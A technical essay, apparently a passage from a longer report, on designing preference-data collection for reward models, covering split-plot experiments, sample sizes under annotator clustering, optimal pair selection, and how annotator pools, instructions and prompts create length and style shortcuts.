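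In a preference collection, the annotator is the whole plot and the pair is the subplot. The lab randomly assigns instructions to annotators within each pool, then randomly assigns pairs of all four kinds (both values of q, both prompt sources) to each annotator. It cannot randomly assign annotators to pools, because they are already either doctors or crowd workers. So bA describes the two groups as recruited, including any differences in pay, age or working habits.

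Jones and Nachtsheim write the cost of the two approaches as follows, where Cw is the cost of setting a hard-to-change factor, Cs the cost of setting an easy one, nw the number of whole plots and ns the number of subplots:

fully randomised: ns(Cw + Cs)

split-plot: nw·Cw + ns·Cs

If training an annotator takes as long as 20 comparisons, a fully randomised collection of 2,200 comparisons, each judged by a newly trained annotator, would take as long as 46,200 comparisons. A split-plot collection in which 88 annotators judge 50 pairs each would take as long as 6,160 comparisons and would produce twice as many judgements.

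A valid analysis needs a separate error term for each size of experimental unit. NIST's *How can I account for nested variation (restricted randomization)?* describes an electroplating experiment with 16 copper strips, in which the electric current changes with each strip but the concentration of the solution changes only after every four. The experiment therefore has 16 units for the effect of the current but only four for the effect of the concentration.

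Jones and Nachtsheim show how treating grouped measurements as independent can reverse an experiment's conclusions, using an example from the textbook by Box, Hunter and Hunter. Engineers tested four coatings on steel bars at three furnace temperatures. They heated the furnace six times, twice to each temperature, with four bars in each heat. Treating the 24 bars as independent gives a p-value of 0.003 for temperature and 0.386 for the coatings, so temperature seems to matter and the coatings do not. The split-plot analysis gives 0.209 for temperature and 0.002 for the coatings, and the p-value for their interaction falls from 0.852 to 0.024. The results reverse because heats at the same temperature varied so much. The two heats at 370 degrees averaged 82 and 138 on the measure of corrosion resistance, a gap about as large as the difference between the averages for 360 and 370 degrees.

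A lab that treats every comparison as independent makes the same error. It will too readily conclude that pools or instructions differ, and it may overlook effects of prompts and styles, which vary within each annotator's work. The usual remedy is a mixed model, which here adds a random term for each annotator to the equation.

Sometimes the whole plot is a group of annotators rather than one person. If one company supplies all the crowd workers and another supplies all the specialists, the pool effect includes every difference between the companies, and hiring more people from the same two companies will not separate the effect of the pool from the effect of the company. Jones and Nachtsheim advise resetting a hard-to-change factor between whole plots even when its level stays the same. Here, that would mean recruiting each pool at least twice, from different suppliers or in different months,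 and training each intake from the beginning.

### How many comparisons?

Suppose the lab wants to detect a 53% win rate for the longer response, where 50% would mean no pull, using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success. If all judgements are independent, it needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47))² / 0.03² ≈ 2,200

Judgements by the same annotator are not independent, because people differ in how much they like long answers. The intraclass correlation measures how strongly one person's judgements resemble each other. Even a value of 0.02 means that annotators' rates of choosing the longer response have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. If each annotator judges m pairs, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × 0.02. For 50 pairs each, the factor is 1.98, and the lab needs about 4,300 comparisons from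 87 people.

A lab that stopped at 2,200 comparisons and allowed for the clustering in its analysis would have only about an even chance of finding the effect. Ignoring the clustering would raise that chance to about 73%, but it would also raise the risk of a false alarm from the nominal 5% to about 16%.

Additional judgements from the same annotators help less and less. If each annotator judges 200 pairs, the lab needs 54 annotators, for a total of about 10,800 comparisons. With fewer than 44 annotators, no number of comparisons is enough.

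The four groups in the design could have 22 annotators each, which gives 4,400 comparisons, or 275 per cell. The margin of error for a single cell is five or six percentage points, too wide to show much, but the design works because every cell contributes to the estimate of every coefficient.

Comparing conditions takes more data than measuring the overall pull. Detecting a three-point difference between two pools takes about 8,700 independent comparisons, four times as many as detecting a three-point departure from 50%. Accounting for clustering raises the number to about 17,300. Detecting the same difference between prompt sources takes only about 8,500, because each annotator judges both kinds of prompt and a personal taste for length cancels out. Testing an interaction, such as whether the warning lowers the win rate by three points more in one pool than in the other, would take about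 35,000 comparisons even before accounting for clustering. Few labs would collect that many for a single interaction, so a design of ordinary size will detect only large interactions.

All these figures describe win rates. When the responses in a pair also differ in quality, that difference nearly determines many choices, so length has less effect on the win rate. With bQ = 1, a pull of 0.12 raises the average win rate only to 52.4%, and the regression needs about 2,800 independent comparisons instead of 2,200 to detect it.

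The lab must also decide whether the four groups should judge the same pairs. Suppose two judgements of the same pair correlate at 0.2, beyond what q explains. Sharing pairs, a form of blocking, then reduces this source of variation in the pool difference by a fifth. But 4,400 judgements then cover only 1,100 pairs, which raises the variance of b0 by 60% if the lab wants its conclusion to hold for new pairs. The lab should therefore share pairs if it mainly wants to compare annotators, and use more distinct pairs if it mainly wants to know whether length influences judgements.

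### Letting an algorithm choose

Two-level factors suit choices that a lab can set, such as the instructions. They are less suited to responses, which differ in many ways at once and by varying amounts. A lab may also have a million candidate pairs but only enough money to label ten thousand. With optimal design, the lab calculates which pairs would reveal most about the coefficients, instead of using a grid of factor combinations.

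Let z be the list of feature differences between the two responses in a pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear score, the information in a set of comparisons is the matrix

M = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. D-optimality means choosing the pairs that make the determinant of M as large as possible, which makes the joint confidence region for all the coefficients as small as possible.

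If length and quality are the only features, and each pair is written with its longer response first, z is (1, q). Suppose the longer response is worse in a share s of the pairs, and p(1 − p) is the same for all of them. The determinant is then proportional to 4s(1 − s), which is 0.36 for the original set, where the longer response was worse in ten of the 100 pairs, and reaches its maximum of 1 when s is one half. An algorithm that maximises the determinant would therefore pick pairs whose longer response is worse until they made up half the set, which is the design a statistician would have chosen by hand.

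The factor p(1 − p) is largest for an even match, at 0.25. It falls to 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time and to about 0.01 at 99%. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) leave out this factor, so they can choose all the questions before anyone answers one. They use a small example to show that random sampling can be slow when only one question in a large set carries information about some feature. Random sampling rarely picks that question, while the optimal design picks it often. In tests on 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, their method needed 150 queries to match the lowest ranking error that the best rival reached with 500. On 2,000 questions from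 Anthropic's preference data, it needed 300 where the rivals needed 1,000. In both tests, a formula fitted to the real data generated the feedback, so the tests included no human inconsistency beyond what the formula captures.

Shen and colleagues keep p(1 − p) and update it as labels arrive, a procedure they call active reward modelling. In each round they draw 500 prompts, assemble about 20,000 candidate pairs, select 125 to 1,000 of them for labelling and retrain the reward model. They take z from the reward model's last layer before the final score. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models, using published reward models in place of annotators. The two D-optimal rules gave the best and most stable results, and smaller batches worked better than larger ones.

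Small batches are awkward with human annotators, who would have to wait for retraining between batches. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) instead use optimal design to select whole batches of comparisons, so several people can work at once.

### Choosing annotators along with pairs

An algorithm can also choose which annotators judge. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives each annotator a reliability β for each type of question. The probability of a choice becomes p = σ(β θ·z), where θ is the set of reward weights shared by all annotators, and the information from a comparison becomes β² p(1 − p) z zᵀ.

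Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. When two responses' scores differ by 2, the information factor β² p(1 − p) is 0.105 for an annotator with reliability β = 1 but only 0.071 for one with β = 2, because the more reliable annotator's choice is almost certain in advance. When the scores differ by 0.5, the factors are 0.24 and 0.79, so reliable annotators are most useful for comparing responses with similar scores.

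They tested the method in a simulation with 1,000 comparisons and on PRISM, a public dataset that records who made each judgement. On PRISM, they trained reward models on at most 5,000 comparisons, then used each model to pick one of several responses to each question. A model's score is the average human rating of the responses it picked.

| What the algorithm chose | Error in the simulation | Rating on PRISM, batches of 50 | Rating on PRISM, batches of 100 |
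|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations and annotators | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Conversations only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, every selection method did much better than choosing at random. On PRISM, the joint method still came first, but choosing only the conversations did worse than choosing at random. The advantages are also small. Batch size should not affect random selection, yet random selection's rating changed by 0.6 points between the two batch sizes, which is more than the joint method's lead over it at the larger size. Liu and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant.

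Leaving out p(1 − p) may lose very little in practice, and it lets a lab finish the calculation before collection starts. Liu and colleagues point out that the design is not guaranteed to be optimal without this term, and in their simulation a method that omitted it had an error of 1.84, compared with 1.48 for their own way of choosing conversations. On PRISM, however, the method that omitted it did slightly better, with a rating of about 68.7 compared with 68.4. Mukherjee and colleagues had tried a more adaptive design and seen no benefit for pairs.

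### Which responses to put together

All the pairs so far have contained two responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) tried pairing responses to different prompts. With 40,000 judgements, again from a published reward model, these cross-prompt pairs produced better reward models than same-prompt pairs.

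To find out why, they scored ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial datasets. One paired the two middle-ranked responses, and the other paired the best with the worst. Cross-prompt pairing helped greatly in the dataset of similar responses and made little difference in the other. Randomly drawn pairs had score gaps close to those of the similar pairs, which suggests that annotators in ordinary collection often choose between two responses that barely differ. Shen and colleagues likewise found that cross-prompt pairs improved every selection rule they tested.

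Comparing responses across prompts has a drawback for detecting shortcuts that neither experiment measured. Anything the prompt determines cancels out only when both responses answer the same prompt. If easy questions get short, correct answers and hard ones get long, doubtful answers, then topic, length and quality all vary together in comparisons across prompts. People may also find it hard to say whether a poem is better than an explanation of a tax rule, whereas a reward model avoids this problem by scoring each response separately. A lab can get the benefit of varied pairs without crossing prompts by generating more varied responses to the same prompt.

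### What selection cannot separate

These algorithms can separate only features included in their representation of the responses. Suppose that, for the 100 pairs, z records only length and the current reward model gives the longer response its best-fitting bonus of 2.2 points. The predicted probability is then 0.9 for every pair, and each contributes the same 0.09 to the information. The ten pairs that would expose the shortcut look no more useful than the other 90, so the algorithm does not favour them, and the labelled set will probably have the same 90/10 split as the pool. Adding q to z changes this result, as the determinant calculation showed.

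Real representations contain far more than length. Liu and colleagues used 3,072 numbers from a language model, while Mukherjee and colleagues compressed questions and answers in the Anthropic data to six numbers each. Even a large representation does not necessarily distinguish a correct answer from a confident wrong one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative features. Their procedure may make such features harder to obtain, because it retrains the features on the labels collected so far. If length already predicts most of those labels, training does little to make the last layer represent anything else.

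The annotator model of Liu and colleagues has a similar gap. It lets annotators differ only in how reliably they follow a common reward. A pool that consistently prefers long answers has different reward weights, which β cannot express. If such annotators supply most of the data, the fitted reward will include their preference for length, and a specialist who disagrees with them will appear unreliable. In the sixteen-cell design, the same disagreement would appear in bA.

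The published tests do not show how much this matters, because they measured how quickly a reward model learned to rank responses, or the quality of the responses it scored highest, and did not deliberately reverse a spurious correlation. Faster learning is valuable, but a model can also learn shortcuts faster.

A lab could combine the two approaches by fixing the annotator groups and instructions as in the split-plot design and letting an algorithm choose the pairs within each group. For z, the lab would use a short list of features instead of thousands of unlabelled numbers. The list would contain checked quality plus length, formatting and any other suspected shortcuts. Checking quality would be the expensive part, because the algorithm needs q before it can choose, so the lab would have to check candidate pairs that no annotator will judge.

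## What changes when other people judge, or the same people get other instructions?

The sixteen-cell design used made-up values for the effects of pools and instructions. Experiments give some idea of the real values, and the evidence is better for instructions because a lab can assign them at random.

### One task, five layouts

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, ran an experiment worth copying. They asked 917 people in the United States whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same tutorial, with the same definitions and examples, and only the layout of the task differed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. They collected three judgements of each tweet in every layout, using the same 3,000 tweets throughout, so a difference between layouts can't be due to the tweets or, apart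 from chance, the people.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive | Accuracy of hate-speech model | Accuracy of offensive-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 68.1% | 80.2% |
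| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 69.6% | 79.4% |

The gap between 26.8% and 33.5% is too wide to be chance. Each person judged up to 50 tweets, so the judgements are clustered, but even if judgements by the same person correlated at 0.1, the gap would be about four standard errors. The evidence for the small gaps is weaker. Kern and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.93 for the difference between 29.6% and 28.2%, but treating all 18,000 or so judgements as independent gives only about 2, and clustering normally lowers it further.

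It is unclear why the single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Its hate-speech button came first in the list, and people may have ticked one box and moved on. Seeing both options together may also have made them think harder about the distinction. The researchers could not separate these explanations, and they regret leaving out a sixth layout with the buttons reversed. In the two layouts where people went through all their tweets twice, people used each label less often when it came in the second round, which is consistent with fatigue.

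The right-hand columns of the table come from BERT, a small, older language model. The researchers trained it ten times on each layout's labels and tested it on judgements from all five layouts. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it. They differ by at most three points, but the models' predictions differ more. For offensive language, models trained on any two of the multi-screen layouts agreed closely, at 0.86 to 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the single-screen model was only 0.68 to 0.75. The single-screen layout therefore affected the model's predictions in a way that did not average out over thousands of labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use this layout, because it needs the fewest clicks.

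All this concerns classification by older models. Layout may matter as much when people compare two chatbot responses, but this is a guess. It rests on survey researchers' long-standing finding that wording and order sway answers about opinions more than answers about facts, and a preference is closer to an opinion. The experiment also can't show which layout is right. Kern and colleagues found that none was clearly best, and they advise collectors to vary the layout. A lab could repeat their design with comparisons by randomly assigning annotators to layouts, having them judge the same pairs, training a reward model on the judgments from each layout, and testing every model on pairs where the longer response is worse.

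### Asking a different question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied preferences between paths on a grid rather than between texts. A delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared short stretches of driving.

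An algorithm that learns from such choices has to assume what people base them on. People might go by the points collected along the path so far, which the paper calls partial return, or by how good the driver's decisions were, given what lies ahead. The paper measures the latter by regret, which is how far the decisions fall short of the best available ones. The two can conflict, since a detour for a coin adds a point but may still be a mistake. The researchers tried to get people to judge on one basis or the other, and counted how many choices matched it.

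| What the researchers changed | People per group | Match with points so far (control → changed) | Match with good decisions (control → changed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each path | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people, then tested them on the same kind of task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people, then tested them on a different task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
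| Reworded the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the number worked well, but a real lab could not do it because it would already need to know the reward. In training, people learned to calculate the relevant quantity and practised on pairs with feedback. This raised the match in three of the four cases. In the fourth, people who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game did no better than the control group. They also reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to count points.

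Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", the simplest change, made people's choices match the points earned so far more often, by ten percentage points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" made no clear difference. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, that wording lowered the match with good decisions from 65.9% to 61.2%. Another wording, meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ends up, raised the match with its target from 67.8% to 69.4%. Neither of the last two differences was statistically significant.

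Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, but the significance tests treat each choice as a separate observation. If each person's choices correlate with one another at 0.05, the standard error of the ten-point gap grows from about 3.3 points to 6, and the gap could be due to chance. After the same correction, the 22-point effect of training on points so far is still significant, but the 6.6-point effect of training on good decisions is not. The trained groups also saw a reworded question ("which path has the highest score so far?"), so that experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of wording.

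Instructions can make annotators more predictable without making their data more useful. People trained to judge by the points scored so far did this much more consistently than the control group, but the rewards learned from their choices led to good driving less often. The researchers attribute this to the formula, which often cannot determine the reward from such data.

### When everyone agrees

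Developers often judge instructions by whether annotators agree more after reading them. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) revised their instructions over several pilot rounds while building *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test set for reward models that handle images. The main improvement was telling annotators to focus on major errors and omissions. The share of responses for which all three annotators agreed on whether the response was correct rose from 0.61 to 0.75. For comparisons, the rate of what the paper calls "non-disagreement" rose from 0.63 to 0.75. Because the pilots ran in succession without random assignment, practice or different examples may account for part of the gain.

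Higher agreement can also hide a bias that all annotators share. Return to the balanced set, in which the longer response is better in half of the pairs, and suppose that three annotators judge each pair independently. If each picks the better response a little under 85% of the time, all three agree on 61% of pairs. New instructions could raise agreement to 75% in either of these ways:

| After the new instructions | Better response chosen when it is longer | Better response chosen when it is shorter | All three agree | Longer response wins |
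|---|---|---|---|---|
| More careful judgement | 91% | 91% | 75% | 50% |
| More careful judgement, plus a pull toward length | 99% | 81% | 75% | 59% |

Agreement is the same in both rows, and accuracy has risen to about 90% in both. A lab that looked only at those two measures would not notice that its annotators had begun to favour length.

An instruction to penalise omissions could plausibly have this effect, because a longer response usually leaves less out. Yasunaga and colleagues had a good reason for the instruction, because a caption such as "this is a photo of a person" contains no error but is still a poor description. But we can't tell from the agreement figures whether their annotators also became more tolerant of padding. A lab that revises its instructions should track the win rate of each suspected feature alongside agreement, and keep some annotators on the old version for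 comparison.

### Other judges

Evidence on the effect of changing the pool of judges is much weaker. An ideal study would have two pools judge the same pairs of responses, with one stylistic feature varied and quality held constant. None of the available studies does all of this.

Experts and crowdworkers read the same text differently. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), both groups annotated conversations in which one person responds to another's troubles. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert considered the response dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. This figure may overstate the gap because one crowdworker is enough for a conversation to count. If three crowdworkers read each conversation and each had an independent 20% chance of seeing validation or understanding, at least one would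 do so in about 49% of conversations.

Experts are not always less drawn to machine-written style than other people are. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) compared two versions of survey questions, one that a language model had generated and one that a model had pretested. The 238 ordinary participants split roughly evenly, while most of the 13 experts preferred the generated version on each of the three questions. With so few experts, even a 10 to 3 split on a question could be chance. And if the generated questions were clearer, as the experts judged, the preference does not reflect a shortcut.

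The most direct work on a stylistic feature concerns words that chatbots overuse. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT rewrite scientific abstracts with and without words such as "delve", "underscore" and "surpass", and asked 201 people in India which version they preferred. The words made no significant difference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% chose the version without the overused words, perhaps because participants had already learned to associate "delve" with AI. The researchers acknowledge that their method changed quality along with style, because forcing "surpasses" into an abstract that reports nothing being surpassed makes the abstract worse.

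Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), avoided this. They compared a version of Meta's Llama model from before preference training with the finished model, and scored each word by how much more often the finished model used it. Then they generated 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, dropped any containing the most notorious overused words, and paired high-scoring with low-scoring versions of almost equal length. They recruited 400 people in English-speaking countries of the Global South, where AI companies often hire annotators, and excluded nearly half for inattention or haste. In 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs, participants preferred the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

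The paper calls this preference highly significant, but its figures don't quite support that. The main test treats all ratings as independent. A further analysis allows for differences among people and pairs, but its reported significance is for a difference from 0%, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes 50%. Much of the uncertainty comes from having only 30 pairs, and more raters would not reduce that part.

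Preferences also varied by word. Versions containing "nuanced" won 46.6% of their comparisons, compared with 54.5% for the other high-scoring versions, though the researchers noticed this after the fact.

The participants were Indian in one study and mostly African in the other, but the studies also used different words, models and ways of making the pairs, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who judged. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, location, dialect or the task itself explains what annotators like. They checked a collection of texts in many varieties of English and found no support for the popular theory that "delve" and similar words come from the English of countries such as Nigeria.

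They also suggest that time pressure plays a part, because annotators who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. This is plausible but untested. Neither experiment varied the time allowed, and both paid about $15 an hour, probably more than many commercial annotators earn. A lab could test the idea cheaply by randomly assigning a minimum reading time and comparing how often annotators prefer text with the suspect feature.

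### Can a reward model find the differences?

If groups of people reward different things, their past choices should help to predict their future ones. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for such differences in PRISM and in Community Alignment, a larger dataset from five countries. They wrote the reward that person u gives to a response as

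r(u, x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w + d(u))

where e(x, y) is a list of numbers from an existing reward model, w is a set of weights that everyone shares, and d(u) is that person's departure from them. V converts the weights into a direction in the space of those numbers. Setting every d(u) to zero leaves one reward for the whole population, so the drop in accuracy measures what the individual terms contribute.

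On Community Alignment, the drop was within a fraction of a percentage point of zero, even for people with more than 250 comparisons each. Adapting the model to a new person from only five comparisons made its predictions worse by about a point, but the shared weights alone improved on the original reward model by about three points.

The method can find differences when they are large. In an artificial population with built-in preferences, a person's own weights predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than another person's weights did. Eldagla and colleagues also added opposing preferences to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They add that weaker differences, or ones that the reward model's numbers do not capture, could still exist.

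This result matters less than it may seem for a lab choosing annotator pools, because it concerns individuals, whose tastes are hard to measure. With 15 comparisons, the margin of error on how often one person picks the longer response is about 25 percentage points. For a pool of 500 people with 15 comparisons each, it is a little over one point. A difference between pools could therefore be easy to measure even when no individual's difference from the average is.

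### Disagreement is not always error

A well-measured difference between pools may reflect different needs rather than a shortcut. Patients may want a plain explanation and doctors a technical one, and each group may be right about what it needs. Juzek and Ward similarly argue that whether models overuse a word depends on whose expectations they ought to meet, and that the people who rate the responses are often not the people who complain about them. If a lab treats every difference between pools as contamination, it will train the model to ignore whatever matters to only one group.

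A training method that relies only on what every pool of judges rewards to the same degree may discard quality and keep the shortcut. Suppose specialists choose the response with the correct drug dosage 90% of the time, and crowd workers choose it 55% of the time because they can't check the dosage. Both pools choose the longer of two equally good responses 58% of the time. The method would discount the correct dosage and keep the preference for length.

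Comparing the pools in this example doesn't expose the length bias because both pools share it. Suppose each pool's bias toward length is s + d, where s is common to all pools and d is specific to that pool. Subtracting one pool from another removes s. Adding ten more pools makes the estimates of d more precise but doesn't help estimate s, so a lab that sees no differences may become more confident that no bias exists. Juzek and Ward suggest diversifying the workforce as one remedy for word overuse, but this would only dilute preferences that some groups don't share.

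Different pools can easily share an influence, because they usually work in the same interface. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggested labels shifted their own labels toward them. Whether experts would resist better is an open question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite findings that people change their judgements when they believe they are teaching an AI system, sometimes overriding their own view to instil a norm. Annotators in every pool usually know they are teaching an AI system.

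A software error can produce the same pattern without any human bias. Eldagla and colleagues found that published code for an earlier method stored each preferred response as ordinary text and each rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. Accuracy on held-out data was about 98% and fell to 59% after they fixed the error. Changing the annotators would not have exposed the error, because the brackets marked the rejected response no matter who rejected it.

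### What overlap, checked labels and warnings can settle

If every pool judges the same pairs, the pairs at least can't be the cause of a difference between pools. Eldagla and colleagues did this with their artificial population. If each person had judged only responses written for that person, a single shared reward could have predicted everyone's choices by detecting which responses were tailored, and personal tastes would have been undetectable.

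Showing some pairs to the same person twice adds information about attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges carefully a share η of the time and otherwise guesses. The chance that the two answers to a repeated pair agree is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. This matters for comparing pools, because carelessness looks like a lack of bias. If two pools share a taste that makes careful members pick the longer response 58% of the time, and one pool guesses on 40% of its comparisons, that pool's rate is only 54.8%. The three-point difference says nothing about values. With δ at zero, repeated pairs would reveal the cause, since the careless pool would agree with itself 80% of the time and the other pool always.

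However, high self-agreement does not rule out a consistent bias. An annotator who always picks the longer response never contradicts an earlier answer, so they get a perfect self-agreement score.

As in the sixteen-cell design, only an outside standard can expose a bias that everyone shares. Expert labels could serve as that standard, but Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that an annotator who disagrees with an expert is not necessarily wrong. In three of the four preference datasets they examined, many pairs are close calls, so an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator to tell careful work from careless work. The fourth dataset, where most preferences are clear, needed far fewer.

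A bias that a whole pool shares is easier to measure, because the checked pairs can be spread over all its members. These pairs should have a demonstrable answer, and the check has to cover the reasoning as well as the final answer. For the knowledge and mathematics questions in Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga and colleagues had specialists read responses that reached the correct final answer, and discarded about 40% of the examples because the reasoning was flawed.

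Checked pairs also help separate error from legitimate disagreement. If crowd workers choose long wrong answers more often than specialists do, they are making more mistakes, whatever their values. If the gap appears only on requests for advice, it may reflect differences in what each group finds useful. A gap on one kind of prompt may not carry over to the other, since people may admire detail in a recommendation and ignore it in a calculation.

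Instructions that name the feature, like the warning in the sixteen-cell design, can be used to test for a shortcut without a second pool of annotators. If a random half of annotators get the warning and choose the longer response less often than the rest, length was probably influencing choices that annotators could make differently. This test works even when every pool has the same bias. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a similar instruction when they trained people to judge by good decisions, telling them not to pick a path merely because its score so far was higher. They did not test that instruction separately from the rest of the training, so its own effect is unknown.

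A warning can also change choices because people obey it without agreeing with it. Participants trained to judge by the points scored so far mostly did so, but when asked afterwards how often they agreed with that rule, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained to judge by good decisions. A lab could ask its annotators the same question after its warning. Those who comply but disagree may think the longer answers were more helpful, and the lab then has to decide whether its definition of padding is right.

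A fall in the win rate also doesn't show whether the warning has overcorrected. Checked pairs do, so a lab that can afford only one of these measures should probably choose checked pairs.

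## How should prompts and responses be chosen so that style does not follow quality?

A lab needs a dataset in which the shorter, plainer or less agreeable response is better about as often as it is worse. Ordinary collection produces few pairs in which it is better, so the lab has to pick prompts that produce more of them, get models to write more varied responses, or edit existing responses.

### Whose prompts people judge

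In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators wrote their own prompts and judged the answers. Those working on helpfulness asked for assistance and chose the more helpful response. Those working on harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful response, and the dataset treats the other one as preferred. The data therefore don't show which answers to ordinary requests people would have chosen for harmlessness, or which answers to provocative prompts they would have chosen for helpfulness.

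Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) later filled these gaps with synthetic labels, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used them to control how closely the prompts follow the aims. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with both aims equally common, and varied

ρ = P(type of prompt = annotator's aim)

At ρ = 1, the data have the same structure as the original collection. At ρ = 0.5, prompt type carries no information about the aim, as if the lab had assigned prompts at random.

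They trained three kinds of reward model on each set, and each received the text and the aim but not the prompt type. The base model feeds everything into one network. The multihead model converts the text into features that both aims share, then scores those features with a separate network for each aim. The adversarial model adds another network that predicts the aim from the shared features, while training adjusts the features to make that prediction fail. Because aim and prompt type are correlated in the data, features that don't reveal the aim shouldn't reveal the prompt type either, which makes the prompt type harder to use as a shortcut.

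The table shows accuracy on new pairs. In mismatched pairs, the aim and the type of prompt differ.

| ρ in the training data | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, mismatched pairs | 54.9% | 55.9% | 56.7% | 58.4% | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| Multihead, mismatched pairs | 53.8% | 56.3% | 58.6% | 60.6% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| Adversarial, mismatched pairs | 53.5% | 58.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 63.0% | 63.7% |
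| Adversarial, matched pairs | 68.4% | 68.4% | 67.9% | 67.6% | 67.3% | 66.3% |

At ρ = 1, every model scores below 55% on mismatched pairs, and the adversarial model, the most elaborate of them, does worst. A more elaborate model can't make up for a lack of mismatched comparisons, but it can benefit a lot from a few. Replacing a tenth of the data with mismatched comparisons raises the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched pairs by 5.4 points, more than half the gain from full randomisation, without reducing its accuracy on matched pairs. The base model gains only one point from the same change. At ρ = 0.5, accuracy on matched pairs falls by about two points, probably because only 15,000 of the 30,000 training comparisons are then matched.

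A lab could try this cheaply by having annotators spend a tenth of their time on prompts that other people wrote and leaving the rest of the collection as it is. The gain might not be as large with real annotators, because the mismatched labels were synthetic. The models were also given each annotator's aim, which a lab usually doesn't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking annotators for a short reason with each choice so that the lab could infer the aim.

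### Prompts that call for different lengths

The right length also depends on the prompt, as the example of summaries and creative writing showed. Suppose the reward falls with the distance between a response's length and the ideal length for its prompt. If two responses are equal except that one has 100 words and the other has 300, the shorter one is better when the ideal is below 200 words. A lab could mix requests for quick answers with requests for full guides so that the longer response is better in half of the pairs.

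A model that reads the prompt can still use length as a shortcut despite this kind of balance. Suppose 50 prompts ask for a brief answer, and the shorter response is better for all of them. Among 50 ordinary prompts, the longer response is better for 45. A model that measures only length gets at most 55 of the 100 pairs right. A model that also detects requests for brevity gets 95 right without judging quality on the ordinary prompts. The lab has to balance the pairs within each kind of prompt, which requires more varied responses to the same prompts.

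### Why more sampling gives little variety

Labs usually get several responses to a prompt by sampling. The model picks each next word at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so repeated runs produce different text, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choices are. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested whether these responses differ in ways that matter to people.

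The researchers studied values using two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses each. The researchers had selected three of the responses, one for each end of a scale and one in between, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. People's choices varied widely within every country.

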